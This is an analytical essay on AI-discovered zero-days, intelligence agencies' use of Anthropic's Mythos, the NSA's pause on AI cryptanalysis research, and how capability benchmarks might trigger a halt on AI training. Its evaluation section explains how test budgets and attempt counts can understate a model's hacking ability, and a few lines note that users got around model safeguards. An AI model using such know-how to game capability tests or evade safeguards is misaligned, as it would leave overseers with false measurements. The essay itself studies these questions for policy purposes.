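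Once Anthropic reports a flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, but an agency that found it independently can still use it until the maker patches it and the target installs the patch. By Healey's figures, organisations take an average of 243 days to install one. Suppose others, using AI, find each flaw after an average of only eight months, makers patch it at once, and targets take another eight months to install the patch. The agency could then use each flaw for about sixteen months on average. With 50 finds a year, it would have about 67 usable flaws at a time, nearly twice the 35 in the table. A slow maker would raise the number further. But once a patch is out, criminals and rival services could study it and use the flaw too.

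Criminals who find a flaw themselves can also end its secrecy quickly. In May 2026 Google helped a software maker disclose a vulnerability before a criminal group could carry out a planned mass attack using an exploit probably written with AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that the code contained teaching-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explained that criminals find it hard to use a zero-day for long because extortion keeps forcing them to change targets, so they do best to use it quickly. A foreign intelligence service that finds the same flaw as the NSA may use it quietly for years, whereas a criminal group is more likely to attack thousands of victims in a weekend, making the flaw public.

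For now, an agency with a good model probably benefits from the delay between discovery and repair. It can find new flaws immediately, but it loses the ones it holds only as busy maintainers fix them and slow customers install the patches. Most of the gain will be in neglected software, however, since flaws in Chrome and other well-funded products are already at greater risk of being found and fixed.

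### Matthew Green's argument that usable flaws will run out

In August 2026 the cryptography professor Matthew Green argued that this advantage will soon disappear for the most important software. In *Everything is about to "go dark"*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, he predicted that within two years much of it would probably have no flaws left that attackers could exploit remotely. He welcomed the improvement in security but expected it to be a nightmare for police and intelligence agencies.

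Green began with the spread of encryption. Apple began encrypting the storage on its phones in 2010, and by 2016 nearly a billion people were using WhatsApp, which encrypted their messages by default. The FBI warned that it was "going dark", or losing the ability to read what it had a legal right to read. In 2016 it went to court to make Apple unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, then dropped the demand when an outside company found a way in. For the next decade, agencies kept asking for backdoors, means of access built into a product on purpose, but with less urgency because they could buy hacking tools instead. Apple and Google fixed vulnerabilities as soon as they learned of them, but others kept finding new ones first.

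Green thinks AI will end that lead. Makers are working through decades of old bugs, and many are rebuilding their development systems so that AI checks new code before any person sees it. He also doubts that one government can keep the best tools to itself. The United States temporarily blocked the export of Mythos, but he called the ban mostly pointless because OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot soon showed that their models could find vulnerabilities too. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that agencies that buy commercial hacking tools could end up competing with the AI systems makers use to repair their products.

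The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published a similar argument about existing stockpiles. It predicted that models like Mythos would find zero-days that states had held for years, and that every serious intelligence service would respond by building its own AI.

Green was more worried about what governments would do next. If they could no longer hack phones, they would press companies for backdoors again, and might succeed. The United States would then be weakening its own systems just as it learned to defend them, and foreign adversaries could exploit the weaknesses. He admitted he had no solution.

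For a stockpile of remote exploits to shrink by nine-tenths on his two-year timetable, the average life of a flaw would have to fall to about ten months, even if the agency found nothing new. The agency would then be losing exploits at about eight times the rate RAND measured, whereas public discoveries have risen by a factor of two to four. The timetable is plausible for a browser whose maker fixes hundreds of bugs at a time, but the public figures don't support it for software in general.

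TechCrunch reported on Green's argument at the end of August, and ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026) describes experts' reactions as mixed. One objection is that companies are using AI to write code faster than ever, which adds new flaws while they repair old ones. This objection is strong for business applications and websites but weaker for phones, because breaking into a phone usually requires flaws in its basic operating software. That software changes more slowly, and the few companies that control it can afford to check it constantly. New flaws in web applications would not replace a lost iPhone exploit unless the target kept the same information in one of those applications.

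Neglected software is another reason to expect usable flaws to remain. TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) reports a speech by Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit. He warned that finding flaws with AI is only part of the problem, and that poorly maintained software would become the biggest security risk. An old router whose maker has gone out of business will never receive another patch, even if AI finds its flaws. Agencies could still reach many targets through such equipment and could still steal passwords, but they would find it much harder to read messages on a fully updated phone.

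Companies that unlock phones were still finding flaws in the autumn. In October, Schneier on Security relayed a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, the maker of the police tool GrayKey, had found a way around the iPhone feature that restarts a phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use. The following month, Schneier on Security's *Crypto-Gram* (2026) listed a possible new zero-day in the iPhone's radio connected with Cellebrite, another company that unlocks phones. But GrayKey works on phones that police already hold, while Green's prediction concerns flaws that an attacker can use remotely. Police might therefore keep much of their access to seized phones while intelligence agencies lose the ability to break into phones abroad.

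## Why a security service would oppose a halt

If Green is right that usable flaws in phones and other important software will run out, the intelligence and state security agencies that use them will need better tools to find the few that remain. A halt would stop those tools from improving. These agencies seldom explain their views on AI policy in public, so the case that they would oppose a halt rests on what they could lose and how they have behaved. The best-documented behaviour is the NSA's use of Anthropic's models in 2026.

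### Losing the next model

A service that accepted a halt could keep using the models it already had but would lose the next one, and in 2026 a single new model could greatly increase its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is for what the model could find rather than what it had found. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol in the British tests on a simulated company network.

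How much an agency would gain from such a jump depends on what limits its operations. A model can supply thousands of flaws, but people still have to choose the targets, approve the operations and read the material collected. An agency short of analysts who read Farsi would gain little from a model that finds more flaws, and it could spend the years of a halt learning to use its existing model better. This weakens the argument that an agency would oppose a halt, though perhaps less over time, because newer models can also do some of the operators' work.

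### Replacing flaws that makers patch

As AI shortens the life of secret flaws, an agency has to find new ones faster to keep its stockpile from shrinking. ProPublica describes a meeting in mid-May where dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed the weaknesses Mythos was uncovering in the company's code at an unprecedented rate. Some of those weaknesses could have been in the NSA's stockpile. The agency could not ask Microsoft to leave them unpatched without revealing that it had them, so it would have to look for replacements.

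However, a halt would also restrain Microsoft, so the agency's remaining flaws would probably last longer. An agency also does not need a new flaw for every target. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos could exploit flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows that became public in January and February. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model produced its first demonstration against Windows within 31 minutes. It used 18 of the 21 Windows flaws to crash the machine and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

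Organisations often take months to install a patch, so an agency with a finished model could get into many of them through publicly known flaws. It would do worse against a foreign ministry or army that installs patches within days. An agency needs zero-days most for those targets, and the argument from patching is still a good one for them.

### A rival that might continue

Neither the NSA nor China's Ministry of State Security can see into every data centre in the other's country. If one side stopped training and the other secretly carried on, the side that stopped would eventually face better hacking tools than its own. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend the company's work with the NSA, telling the Financial Times that adversaries will build their own attack agents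 regardless. The speaker was defending a supplier, so the remark is weak evidence of what the NSA thinks, but an agency could easily make the same case.

How sure a service would need to be that its rival would obey a halt depends on how much harm the rival could do by cheating before anyone noticed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with no halt at all, the service would gain one unit from a halt that both sides obeyed and lose nine from a halt that its rival secretly broke. The service should accept only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will comply. If the loss were two units, it would need to be more than about 67 per cent sure.

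A rival that cheated on a halt would do less harm if it started behind, as China does, because it would first have to catch up. Signals intelligence agencies are also better placed than almost anyone to catch a cheat, since breaking into a rival's computers is their job. Some services may see no value in a halt even if everybody obeyed it, so better checks on the rival would not change their minds.

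### What inspectors could learn

Enforcing a halt would require someone to check that training had stopped, and the check could reveal an agency's secrets. Suppose an inspector examines the records of a data centre where the NSA is adapting a model for its own use. The prompts might include the name of a foreign ministry whose mail server the agency wants to enter, and the training examples might include unpatched flaws and working exploits. Even a rival who learned only that the agency had run a long series of tests on one make of router would know which equipment to replace.

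Agencies already carefully hide such details, sometimes even from the companies that build their exploits. The NSA's use of Mythos Preview was also secret at first. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12. A source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed ones.

But an inspector could sometimes verify a halt without entering an agency. Anthropic trained Mythos, so an inspector could confirm at Anthropic that training had stopped without seeing what the NSA did with the finished model. The danger to secrets becomes serious if an agency trains its own models, or if the rules count adapting a finished model as training. The NSA has reportedly let a few Anthropic employees work inside the agency, which suggests that it can tolerate some outsiders, though it would be far less likely to tolerate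 a Chinese inspector.

### The NSA and Mythos, April to June 2026

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which moved in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products and to make its suppliers do the same. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

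Mythos Preview made that ban awkward for the government. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how federal agencies might use the model. Later that month, two sources told Axios that the NSA was already using it, though it was unclear what for. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

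By 1 May the NSA was also looking for flaws in Microsoft's software and comparing Mythos with its other tools. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, relays a Bloomberg report that the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. Microsoft had access to the same model, so if Mythos found a flaw that the agency was keeping secret, Microsoft could soon find it too. The NSA could therefore have learned from the tests which of its exploits might soon stop working, which would be useful even if it never used Mythos to attack anyone.

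In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping to customise the model for "specialized applications". It was unclear whether they also took part in live operations. According to Paganini, the NSA declined to confirm or deny the report. He adds that the arrangement could go ahead despite the Pentagon's ban because the NSA, a national security body, had an exemption.

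Other summaries of the report differed on how far the NSA had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described the agency as already using the model in offensive operations, while TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* said it had begun to explore doing so. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because reports of engineers adapting a model do not show that anyone has used it to attack a foreign network.

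In August, the Russian website SecurityLab made the stronger claim that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*). If that is accurate, the agency had moved beyond preparation. But "testing" could mean anything from scanning for weaknesses to breaking in, and this report alone is not enough to confirm offensive use.

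### The loss of Mythos 5

In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the newest version of the model, because of a Commerce Department order. The order, issued on 12 June, told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Fable 5 was the widely available version with safeguards, and Mythos 5 was restricted to vetted users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

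The government did not publish the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the order followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that people could get around the models' safeguards. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* traces the loss to these export controls, so the White House limits in its headline are the Commerce Department's order. That order was aimed at foreigners, and parts of the NSA lost the model as a side effect.

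Some of the agency's analysts learned on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that they would lose access. That was a week after the order. The delay might mean that the NSA was running the model separately from Anthropic's ordinary service, or only that the notice was slow to arrive.

The work officials described as lost was defensive. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos, which they had been permitted to use through Project Glasswing. Senator Mark Warner had drawn attention to this work on 11 June, when he told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

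Another official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* quotes the official as saying that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. None of these officials mentioned an offensive operation that had to stop, though they would have been very unlikely to disclose one. One of Defense One's sources also said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the model under previous arrangements.

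On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Semafor does not say whether the NSA was among them. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) confirms that the order had affected the NSA and reports that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The exact date on which the analysts who received notice on 19 June regained Mythos 5 is not known, but if the export order was the only obstacle, they were without it for between seven and about twelve days.

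The agencies, or somebody acting for them, evidently wanted the model back. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that negotiations were under way for spy agencies to regain access. This was the closest thing to resistance in the episode, and it was far from a campaign against a halt. The order took away a finished model, whereas a halt on training would have left it in place. The order also lasted less than three weeks, while a halt could deny an agency several generations of new models.

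The NSA may also have had substitutes. In a letter asking the government to lift the order, more than 100 security specialists called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the NSA could have done much of the same work with another company's model. Under a halt that covered every company, the agency would keep those substitutes but get nothing better, so the short interruption in June is probably weak evidence of how it would respond to a long one.

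### Britain, China and Russia

The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. This is evidence that they are evaluating the model, but not that they are using it in attacks. Australia's signals intelligence agency joined Project Glasswing in June. If the NSA shared the flaws it found with the model's help, allies could also benefit without running the model themselves. A halt could therefore disadvantage GCHQ even if it had no offensive AI programme of its own.

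The evidence about China concerns companies more than security services. The flaws that 360's Tulongfeng finds could reach the Ministry of State Security. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers are copying its models' abilities at lower cost through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This suggests that Chinese services would benefit from further AI progress and would particularly dislike a halt that kept American models ahead, though it does not show what the ministry would advise China's leaders to do.

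Russia's position is harder to judge. The Russian broker Operation Zero offers high prices for exploits, which suggests demand for what AI could supply. But a Russian service that relied on other countries' models might welcome a halt that kept the NSA from getting a better one. This is more likely if SecurityLab's report, which describes Russian networks as targets, is true.

### Whether an agency would fight a halt, and win

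An agency can use a tool and still accept some limits on it. American and Soviet forces relied on nuclear missiles throughout the Cold War, yet their governments agreed to cap the number. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows models before their release, so the agency does not seem to want AI to advance as fast as possible in every direction. An agency could value Mythos for its own operations and still conclude that stronger models would leave it worse off.

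An agency that objected might lose. The Commerce Department's order removed a model that the NSA was using, and the NSA either failed to prevent this or did not try. But when its parent department banned Anthropic earlier, the NSA kept its access to the company's models through an exemption, though the ban still applied to the rest of the department.

A security service might ask for an exemption from a halt rather than oppose it. An exemption would be easier to defend in public, and it could leave the service better off than no halt, because its own tools would keep improving while everyone else's did not. But the NSA did not train Mythos, so for an exemption to give it a better model, Anthropic or another developer would have to continue the training that the halt was meant to stop.

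## Why a security service might want AI slowed

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked leading American AI companies to stop some research concerning encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A few months earlier, Anthropic engineers had reportedly been helping the agency adapt Mythos for offensive operations, so the NSA seems to want some AI work to go ahead and some to slow down.

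### What the NSA asked companies to pause

VandeHei says that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause that work.

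The administration asked the companies to stop using AI to look for ways of breaking encryption. This request is narrower than the headline of VandeHei's report, which refers to a scramble to "slow down AI". VandeHei describes no request to stop training more capable models, so this was not a halt in the sense used here. Models that improve at mathematics in general will probably also improve at code-breaking, even if nobody sets them that task. The companies' models would therefore keep becoming better suited to this research while it was paused, and anyone who stole one could use it to look for ways of breaking encryption.

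VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had paused their research, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that they had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds, citing the New York Times, that the NSA wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA has not publicly confirmed any of this.

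The agency has also sent the companies proposed rules. Geo News reports that under these rules, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The rules would restrict research, use and possibly publication, but not training.

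A compulsory first look would bring American practice closer to China's two-day reporting rule. The American rule would cover only cryptography, but the reports would go straight to a spy agency rather than to an industry ministry.

Separately, VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would affect release as well as research. He does not name the models or explain the objections, so it is hard to tell whether the NSA was worried about encryption, ordinary hacking or something else.

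### The warning of 2 December

Anthropic had raised the problem publicly in July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result threatened a system in use. But CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had not settled how companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in the cryptography protecting critical infrastructure.

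Within months the government faced a similar question. In a joint statement on 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand a future quantum computer. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

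On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues outsiders have had to guess from. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that somebody may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign data. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

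An attack can break a curve by cryptographers' standards and still be too slow to use, which helps explain why an agency might want a pause. With the best publicly known method, an ordinary computer needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find a P-256 key. Suppose a new method needed 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the attack is more than 250 million times faster. Yet a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second advance cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. These figures are only illustrative. But an agency that knew of the first advance would have good reason to discourage anyone from looking for the second until it had replaced the curve.

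Replacing the algorithm takes years because it is built into browsers, phones, bank systems and military radios. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave government agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027.

Moving to the new standards may not end the problem either. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind those standards. Outside cryptographers judged that it threatened no cryptography in use, and the government's standards body remained confident in the standards. But Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice, which gives a cautious agency another reason to want more time.

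### What a delay would protect

The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Changing the encryption doesn't protect messages they have already copied, but a delay in breaking the old encryption keeps those messages secret for longer.

Suppose an embassy will switch to new encryption in four years, its cables stay sensitive for ten years after it sends them, and a rival has been recording them all along. If the rival breaks the old encryption six years from now, it can read eight years of cables that are still sensitive, from those sent four years ago to the last ones before the switch. Each year of delay reduces that by one year, so a break eight years from now would expose only six years of sensitive cables.

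An American pause achieves this only if it also delays the rival. It would delay a rival that relied on stolen American research, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. That fear is reasonable after EternalBlue and the thefts at Trenchant. A pause would achieve much less if Chinese researchers were about to find the same mathematics themselves. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely continue the research and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

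According to one source in Geo News, the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But the lead in code-breaking may differ from the general lead in AI, and keeping the results secret also denies rivals a hint about where to look.

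A pause also hurts defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their testing by arguing that finding a weakness early gives people time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released the next day that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks the government should make the decision but hopes it will choose a short pause.

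The NSA's proposed clearances could also shut out skilled people. AI companies employ foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers might lose access to their own research once the government classified it. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The government's attempts to control encryption programs in the 1990s failed.

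### Flaws in classified systems

The NSA also has to protect classified networks from ordinary software flaws, and the June accounts of Mythos suggested that these networks might be vulnerable. Senator Mark Warner gave a second-hand account that the model broke into almost all of them within hours, while an unnamed official said only that it found certain vulnerabilities in that time. No public technical report shows which systems the NSA tested or how much access the model had at the start.

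Even the weaker version gives the agency a reason to want strong models kept from foreign services for a while. If its own testers could find holes that quickly, a rival with a similar model and a way into the network might do the same, and repairing classified systems is likely to take much longer than a few hours. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models able to wreak havoc in computer networks were "months away", according to CyberScoop. But in July CyberScoop cited a report that the overall threat level had not materially changed despite the large number of newly found bugs.

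The tests also give the agency a reason to keep its own access to Mythos. Its red teams used the model to find the flaws, and they could not have done so if Anthropic had never trained it. An official concerned only with defending those networks might therefore want more capable models for the government and a delay for everyone else.

### When other people's AI finds the agency's secrets

The offensive side of the NSA has a similar interest. Anyone with a capable model may find a flaw the agency is exploiting and report it to the software's maker. In the earlier stockpile example, the agency's stock of 345 secret flaws grew tenfold if it alone had AI, but not if everybody did. On these assumptions, restricting public access would help the agency far more than a halt, because it could keep finding many flaws while losing them more slowly.

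Foreign models limit that benefit. If the agency had AI to itself for only 90 days, its stock would rise from 345 to about 455 and then start to fall. To gain much more, it would have to restrain developers abroad as well as American customers.

Whether a weakness in encryption helps the NSA spy depends on who else knows about it. If only the NSA knew how to break a common encryption method, it could read the traffic it collects without hacking anybody's phone. That would be especially valuable if usable flaws in phones run out, as Green predicts. If China learned the same method, Chinese spies could read American traffic too. Once the weakness became public, it would hurt both of the agency's missions, because the NSA's targets would switch to stronger encryption while its own government still had old systems to replace.

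Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. If it did, it might have asked for the pause partly to protect a source of intelligence. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA, in its new guidance, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for national security systems. The agency might have privately known of a weakness, or it might only have been exercising ordinary caution. But the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which encourages foreign targets to change their encryption too. By then, however, at least two companies knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not have counted on keeping them secret for long.

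### A halt for everyone, a halt for rivals, or restricted access

A security service that asks for AI to slow down might want everyone to stop, or only its rivals. It might also want to keep the best models from the public while still using them itself. It could make the same request to an AI company with any of these aims, but the terms it would support in a negotiation would depend on which aim it had.

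| What the service wants | What it would support | What would show that it wants this |
|---|---|---|
| A halt for everyone | An end to training stronger models, including by its own suppliers, with inspectors on both sides | It gives up a better model that it could have kept |
| A halt for rivals | Limits on foreign training and exports, with strict inspection abroad and little at home | Its support ends when the limits bind its own suppliers equally |
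| Restricted public access with continued state use | Testing before release, vetted users and secrecy about findings, but no limit on training | It keeps using or developing what it asks companies to withhold |

A service might want a halt for everyone if it decided that its government had more to lose from stronger AI than it could gain by spying. It would then have to refuse an exemption for itself, since China's Ministry of State Security would demand the same. Little public evidence suggests that the NSA has reached this view. In the December statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA committed to continued American leadership in AI and described its widespread use, "including by cybercriminals and our adversaries", as inevitable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes similar language from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the president's task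 force on advanced AI and oversees the NSA.

Public statements have to follow White House policy, so the agency's private advice could differ. The NSA's own use of the models that VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back would be better evidence. If the NSA also stopped using them, it may have wanted to slow AI in general, but if it kept private copies, it wanted only to restrict who else had them.

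The government's actions give clearer evidence of a desire to stop rivals. The June order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and officials reportedly worried in the autumn about China stealing American work on encryption. But the Commerce Department issued the June order, and parts of the NSA lost access as a result, so the order is poor evidence of what the NSA wanted. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that some security executives warned the order could help American adversaries.

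A security service that wanted to keep a rival country behind in AI could appear in negotiations to want a halt for everyone. While American models lead, a treaty that stopped both countries at once would keep China behind, so the NSA could support equal terms to preserve the American lead. Negotiators could test its motive by asking whether it would accept the same treaty after Chinese companies had caught up. A Chinese service would prefer to delay the treaty until then.

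Restricted access fits the largest share of the evidence, including the White House's resistance to wider use of Mythos. In late June, two weeks after Mythos 5 went offline, the administration allowed it back only for a limited group, which Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The institutions that could regain access included government agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, also offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The NSA's proposed rules for cryptography follow the same pattern of vetted researchers, limits on customers and early knowledge for the agency.

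However, the White House had its own reasons in June, including fears that people could get around the models' safeguards. It lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models within days. The episode shows that the government was willing to hold models back from the public briefly while allowing some official use, but not that the NSA asked for this or would want it to last.

A service that wanted restricted access would probably support a treaty limiting public release, since it would lose little and its rivals' hackers might lose a lot. It would resist a halt on training, because its private access becomes more useful as companies produce better models. The encryption pause could reveal whether the NSA thinks this way. If its own mathematicians are using AI on the problems the companies have set aside, the agency has asked for control of the research rather than an end to it.

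## Who would test the models and declare that a halt is due

For hacking ability to trigger a halt, somebody must measure that ability, and somebody must have the authority to announce that a model has reached the limit. In the United States, the NSA's director already decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The NSA also uses such models, so its director would have a stake in whether a halt is declared.

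### How testers measure vulnerability discovery

The simplest tests use flaws that the tester already knows about. The tester gives the model an old version of a program and checks whether it finds a flaw that the makers have since repaired. In a variant called capture the flag, the tester plants the flaw and hides a short piece of text that the model can reach only by exploiting it. A computer can mark the answers, and human experts can do the same tasks for comparison. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

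An old flaw may be described in a model's training data, so a correct answer can come from memory. Testers also run out of hard tasks. The longest task in one of the AI Security Institute's test sets takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks rated above eight hours on every attempt, so the institute could not determine the longest task the model could handle. A trigger set at 40 hours of expert work would need a new set of tasks.

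Testing on fresh software avoids the memory problem. The tester gives the model a current program and asks for flaws that nobody has reported, as a spy or criminal would. But because there is no list of correct answers, people have to confirm each finding, and they cannot count what the model missed. They can estimate it by running two models separately. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 of these were found by both. The second model found 30 per cent of the first one's flaws, so perhaps it found 30 per cent of all the flaws in the program, and the total would be 100. If the two models tend to notice the same flaws, the true total is higher than this estimate.

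The most elaborate tests simulate a whole attack. In the institute's "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would beat a well-defended target. The institute's later network, Zero Energy, was a harder target.

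A tester's choices can change a model's score. The institute limited its timed tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It allowed 100 million tokens in the simulated attacks, and results were still improving at that limit. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

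Ten attempts are also too few to settle a close case. If a trigger required success in half of all attempts, a model that succeeded half the time on average would still succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six. A tester who wanted to avoid a halt could run only a few attempts with a small budget and report the result honestly.

### Tests that produce new zero-days

Having a model search fresh software is the most informative test of its ability to discover flaws, because any success is a real zero-day. Somebody must then decide whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. A company that runs the test can report the flaw directly to the software's maker. If the NSA or one of its contractors runs it, the government has discovered the flaw and faces an equities decision.

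Testers have their own reason to delay disclosure. Once a maker publishes a patch, the flaw may appear in the next model's training data, and the tester can no longer use it as a test question. A tester who keeps 200 confirmed flaws secret has a good test for next year's models, but everyone who runs the software stays exposed in the meantime.

An intelligence agency could also build a test from the flaws in its stockpile. It would know the right answers, and no model could have read them. If a commercial model found 30 of 100 secret flaws in a week, the agency would also learn that the model's other users could find those 30. A test like this would have to stay classified. The NSA's test may work this way, but the agency has not revealed what the test contains.

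Any such collection would attract thieves, like the "bug jackpot" that Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would offer them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for AI hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), an appeal to the White House, US senator Budd reads the order as also letting the NSA's director decide when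 to share the results with developers and researchers.

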